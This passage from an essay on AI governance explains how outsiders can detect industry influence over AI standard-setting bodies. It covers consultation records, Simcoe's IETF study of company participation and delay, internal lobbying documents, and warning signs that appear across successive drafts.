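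Who responds to a consultation also depends on the body running it. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares AI consultations in three countries, attributes differences in who took part to how each government designed and publicised its consultation. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms 24%. A body that advertises its consultation only to developers can therefore produce an industry majority among commenters and present it as public opinion.

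### The records a body must keep

Each kind of record makes a different check possible.

| Record | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|
| Every dated draft, including the first | When a requirement appeared, weakened or disappeared |
| Comments, with each sender's employer or sector and any paying client | Whose requests succeeded |
| A log of private meetings and the papers companies handed over | What companies asked for outside the comment period |
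| Reasons for accepting or refusing each main request | Whether the body had grounds of its own |
| Attendance at each meeting, by employer | Whether results vary with who took part |
| Objections that members never withdrew | Whether a "consensus" hid a dispute |

The body should start these records before its first meeting, because two years later nobody can reliably reconstruct who attended or which company supplied a paragraph. It can keep dangerous technical details and trade secrets in a sealed file and let an independent reviewer check whether the public version is fair.

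US law requires little public record for voluntary AI guidance. Agencies must normally invite comments on a proposed rule, but the exceptions include general statements of policy and rules that only interpret existing law, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). NIST's voluntary guides probably don't count as rules that need this process, so their public record exists largely because NIST chooses to create it.

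Researchers may have even fewer requests to trace in future, because the European Commission and the Trump administration have both recently taken steps to limit public comment. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) describes how the Commission has saved time by using faster procedures to prepare laws, and the administration by using a "good cause" exception to repeal rules.

### Comparing committees

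A researcher who can't see individual requests may still compare committees that have many company members with committees that have few. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, did this for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards the internet runs on. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

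Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio for each committee from the email addresses on its mailing list, counting those ending in .com or .net as "suits". He then measured how many days each proposal took from its first draft to its last.

Committees with many companies might be slow because they deal with harder technology. Simcoe therefore compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same procedure, often in the same committee, but the IETF doesn't endorse them as standards, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If a high share of companies delays standards but not these documents, technical difficulty is a less likely explanation.

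The main estimate in the 2010 manuscript of Simcoe's article compares 773 standards with 393 other documents. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. The private-sector share on the committees rose by about 30 points over the period, which would add 234 days, or nearly eight months. Other analyses of the data gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point. Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer still, relative to the other documents, perhaps because these authors had less to offer companies in a compromise.

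The study was observational, so something else could explain part of the result. For example, authors may have moved a disputed proposal out of the standards track, although Simcoe tried several ways to correct for this. An email address is also only a rough guide to someone's interests.

The study's larger limitation as evidence of capture is that it measures speed. Simcoe attributes delay to companies holding out for their own technology, so a committee may be slow because companies are fighting each other. If they all wanted the same weak text, they might agree on it quickly. Some delay is also worthwhile, because the technology improves while the committee argues. Simcoe didn't establish whether the slower standards were better for users.

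Researchers can't yet repeat Simcoe's study for AI with much confidence, because the NIST consortium has too few task groups to compare and JTC 21 has too few finished standards. For these bodies, it would be better to test whether groups with more company members set fewer thresholds, but that also requires more finished texts. Simcoe's study was possible because the IETF publishes its drafts and mailing lists. Outsiders can't properly calculate even the suit-to-beard ratio for JTC 21 until CEN and CENELEC disclose its members' employers.

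### Reading internal documents

Internal documents can show why a company wanted a change, which comments and committee lists can't. An email might reveal that a company privately considered a test reliable while telling the committee that it wasn't. Documents can also reveal a company's private requests and the alternatives it rejected. The tobacco industry's files, for example, let researchers see how companies had worked on the standards for testing cigarettes.

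Documents of this kind have occasionally become public quickly in AI policy. In June 2023 TIME published a paper, obtained through freedom of information rules, that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 wasn't high-risk in itself. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved that month didn't treat all such systems as high-risk. The paper shows what OpenAI asked for, but it doesn't prove that the request changed the Act, because other companies and some governments wanted the same thing.

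Most internal documents come out much later, when companies may already have built their products around the standard. A court normally orders a company to hand them over only after somebody has sued and the case has survived early attempts to dismiss it, and the judge may then keep them confidential. Leaks depend on an employee willing to risk their career. Freedom of information laws mostly cover government-held documents, with exceptions for trade secrets and internal deliberations. The US law on CRADAs also lets agencies withhold some research results for up to five years if they resemble confidential business information.

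The documents can also mislead, because leakers choose what to release and lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their successes to their bosses. Researchers should therefore check a lobbyist's claim to have removed a clause against the dated drafts. If the clause had disappeared before the lobbyist's first meeting, the claim is not evidence of influence.

### Warning signs during the work

An observer can spot several possible signs of industry influence while a body is still drafting, without waiting for a lawsuit, although each can have an innocent cause. Most indicate that rules are becoming weaker, so an observer who relied on them would miss a requirement that large companies had made needlessly expensive for their rivals.

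**A threshold becomes a process duty.** One draft might limit how many qualified applicants a hiring program may wrongly reject, while the next only requires the company to document how it manages wrongful rejections. The drafters may have dropped the limit because they had no good evidence for the number or because the right number differs between jobs. If so, they should be able to explain what evidence is missing and when they will revisit the question.

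**The developer chooses the test.** A hospital program and a chatbot need different tests, and the developer may be the only one with enough access to run them. But a guide can allow for this and still set a minimum test that everyone must run. It can also require developers to describe their own tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. If companies resist both requirements, the need for flexibility is a less convincing explanation for letting them choose the test.

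**A definition narrows between drafts.** Suppose "incident" first covers any event in which an AI system could have caused harm, and later covers only death or serious injury. The first version might have given officials too many trivial reports to handle. An observer can take 50 past incidents and count how many each version covers. If the narrower version leaves out cases that most people would want investigated, the body should explain why. Comparing drafts this way also helps with risk categories, such as the discrimination category that the chairs of the EU's code of practice made less demanding.

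**The record shows no dissent.** Members may have settled their differences, or they may speak more freely without detailed minutes. An observer can ask public-interest members whether they withdrew their objections or were overruled. This is harder in the NIST consortium, where members need approval to publish outside articles. To show that its consensus is real, a body could ask each member to confirm in writing that it has no remaining objections.

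**The work is late or never appears.** Companies may be stalling, but a shortage of experts or a change of government can cause the same delay. A public log of where each draft is waiting, and for whom, would help observers identify the cause. If a draft has spent six months with an understaffed agency, the agency needs more staff. If the same two companies have sent it back four times, the draft needs a deadline and a published list of their objections.
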